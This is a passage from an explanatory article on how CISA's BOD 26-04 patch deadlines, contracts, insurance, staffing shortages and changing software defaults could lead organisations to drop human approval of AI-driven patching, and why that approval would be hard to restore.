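### Contracts, insurers and rivals

Deadlines for government agencies can spread to companies through contracts. BOD 26-04 directs agencies to review their contracts with suppliers, and Wiley Rein expects agencies to add the new deadlines to those contracts. Jason Brown of the security company iCounter told ITPro that every contract for a managed platform should set a deadline for installing critical patches and require the supplier to prove it met the deadline.

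Suppliers who overstate their compliance can face criminal charges as well as lose contracts. In December 2025 US prosecutors charged a former manager with fraud for allegedly hiding that a cloud platform lacked security controls required by FedRAMP. The fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison, according to FedScoop's *DOJ says government contractor misled agencies about platform’s FedRAMP compliance*. The case is about concealment, not late patching, but it gives providers that can't meet the new limits good reason not to claim they do. Removing human approval might look like the easiest way to meet those limits.

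Insurers could apply the same pressure to companies that never deal with government. IANS Research thinks it is "easy to foresee" that parts of CISA's directive will end up in cyber-insurance policies, but it gives no example of an insurer that has adopted them. A policy that paid out only if the customer had patched within three days would give the customer a strong reason to remove any step that might delay a patch. It is also conjecture that a court would hold a company to CISA's deadlines after a breach, though a claimant's lawyer would surely mention them.

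The evidence on competition is just as thin. A cloud provider would lose government customers to its rivals if it lost its FedRAMP certification, so it has a commercial reason to patch within the deadlines. But it is guesswork whether companies will give up human approval because their competitors have. Sellers of autonomous patching often say that everyone is moving toward it, and some buyers may believe them.

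### Too few people, and defaults that change

The evidence of a staff shortage is better. Many US agencies, including some large departments, have small security teams and don't know all the machines they own, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov, where DiMolfetta writes, reported in August 2025 that the federal government's chief information officer hoped AI would make up for lost staff in general. If a team of three has to identify exposed machines, test urgent patches and search for intruders, approving patches is one of the few tasks it can drop without buying anything.

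Dropping human approval may not save much time. Reading a set of test results takes minutes, while searching for intruders can take days. A team short of time would gain more from software that finds its machines and runs the tests.

An organisation can also delegate without deciding to. An NHS England alert about fixes for 137 Microsoft vulnerabilities also mentioned that Microsoft was turning on hotpatching by default. That change didn't remove anyone's approval, but hospital staff dealing with the fixes could easily overlook such a notice, and a later default might take away more control. People seldom change these settings unprompted. Few of the open-source projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied had chosen a waiting period for updates before it became the default.

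### Why approval may be hard to bring back

Suppose a department has four people who approve 1,000 patches a year. The department moves them to other work and lets an AI system decide. Three years later, the number of patches has doubled, and after a bad update the department decides to bring back human approval. It would now need eight approvers, and the original four would be out of practice. Its other teams would also have planned their maintenance on the assumption that patches are deployed without waiting for approval.

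The department would also have trouble showing that it needed those eight people. The approvers' records showed which patches they had stopped, but after they left, nobody recorded what they would have caught. The manager who proposes to bring them back must ask for money to prevent outages that might not happen, and will get the blame for the next late patch.

Deadlines could make this harder still. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA will consider each year whether to shorten its limits. Butera explained that CISA chose three days instead of one because agencies would be able to meet a three-day limit. If most agencies dropped approval and regularly finished within a day, the same reasoning would support a one-day limit, though whether CISA would adopt one is conjecture. An agency that had kept its approvers would struggle to meet a one-day limit, since about a quarter of one-day periods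 would fall entirely outside working hours.

Fixed rules are easier to undo than an AI system's authority. An administrator can switch one type of update back to manual approval in a few minutes, though the organisation still needs somebody to approve those updates. The people who wrote the rules also still know roughly what the rules cover.

### When a deadline is the only reason

Suppose the hospital's manager removes approval for the monitoring station because inspectors count late patches. The hospital is still worse off, because in the earlier example removing approval cost about $3,900 more in bad updates, on average, than it saved by preventing attacks.

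A penalty can change that calculation. If a late patch cost the hospital more than $3,900 on average in fines or lost contracts, it would make sense for the hospital to remove approval. Its patients would be no safer, because the fine doesn't make attacks more likely or bad updates rarer. The hospital could cite the penalty to justify its decision, but the people who set the penalty would still have to justify the deadline.

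CISA's public case for its limits rests partly on Verizon's figures on how slowly organisations patch, which Butera and a colleague cited, according to CyberScoop. Those figures don't measure how soon attackers strike. On that, CISA says only that AI "may further narrow" the time defenders have. That may justify a three-day limit on 1% of flaws, but the limit reflects a judgement about risk and feasibility, not a measurement of how long attackers need.

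The distinction is easy to lose as other organisations adopt the same limit. FedRAMP took its limits for KEV flaws from CISA, and insurers may take theirs from either. If all three set a three-day limit, people might mistake one agency's judgement for three separate findings about how fast attackers are. If a regulator chose 12 hours because the average time-to-exploit had turned negative, every company that obeyed the rule would be relying, perhaps unknowingly, on that disputed average, which is a weaker basis than CISA's judgement.
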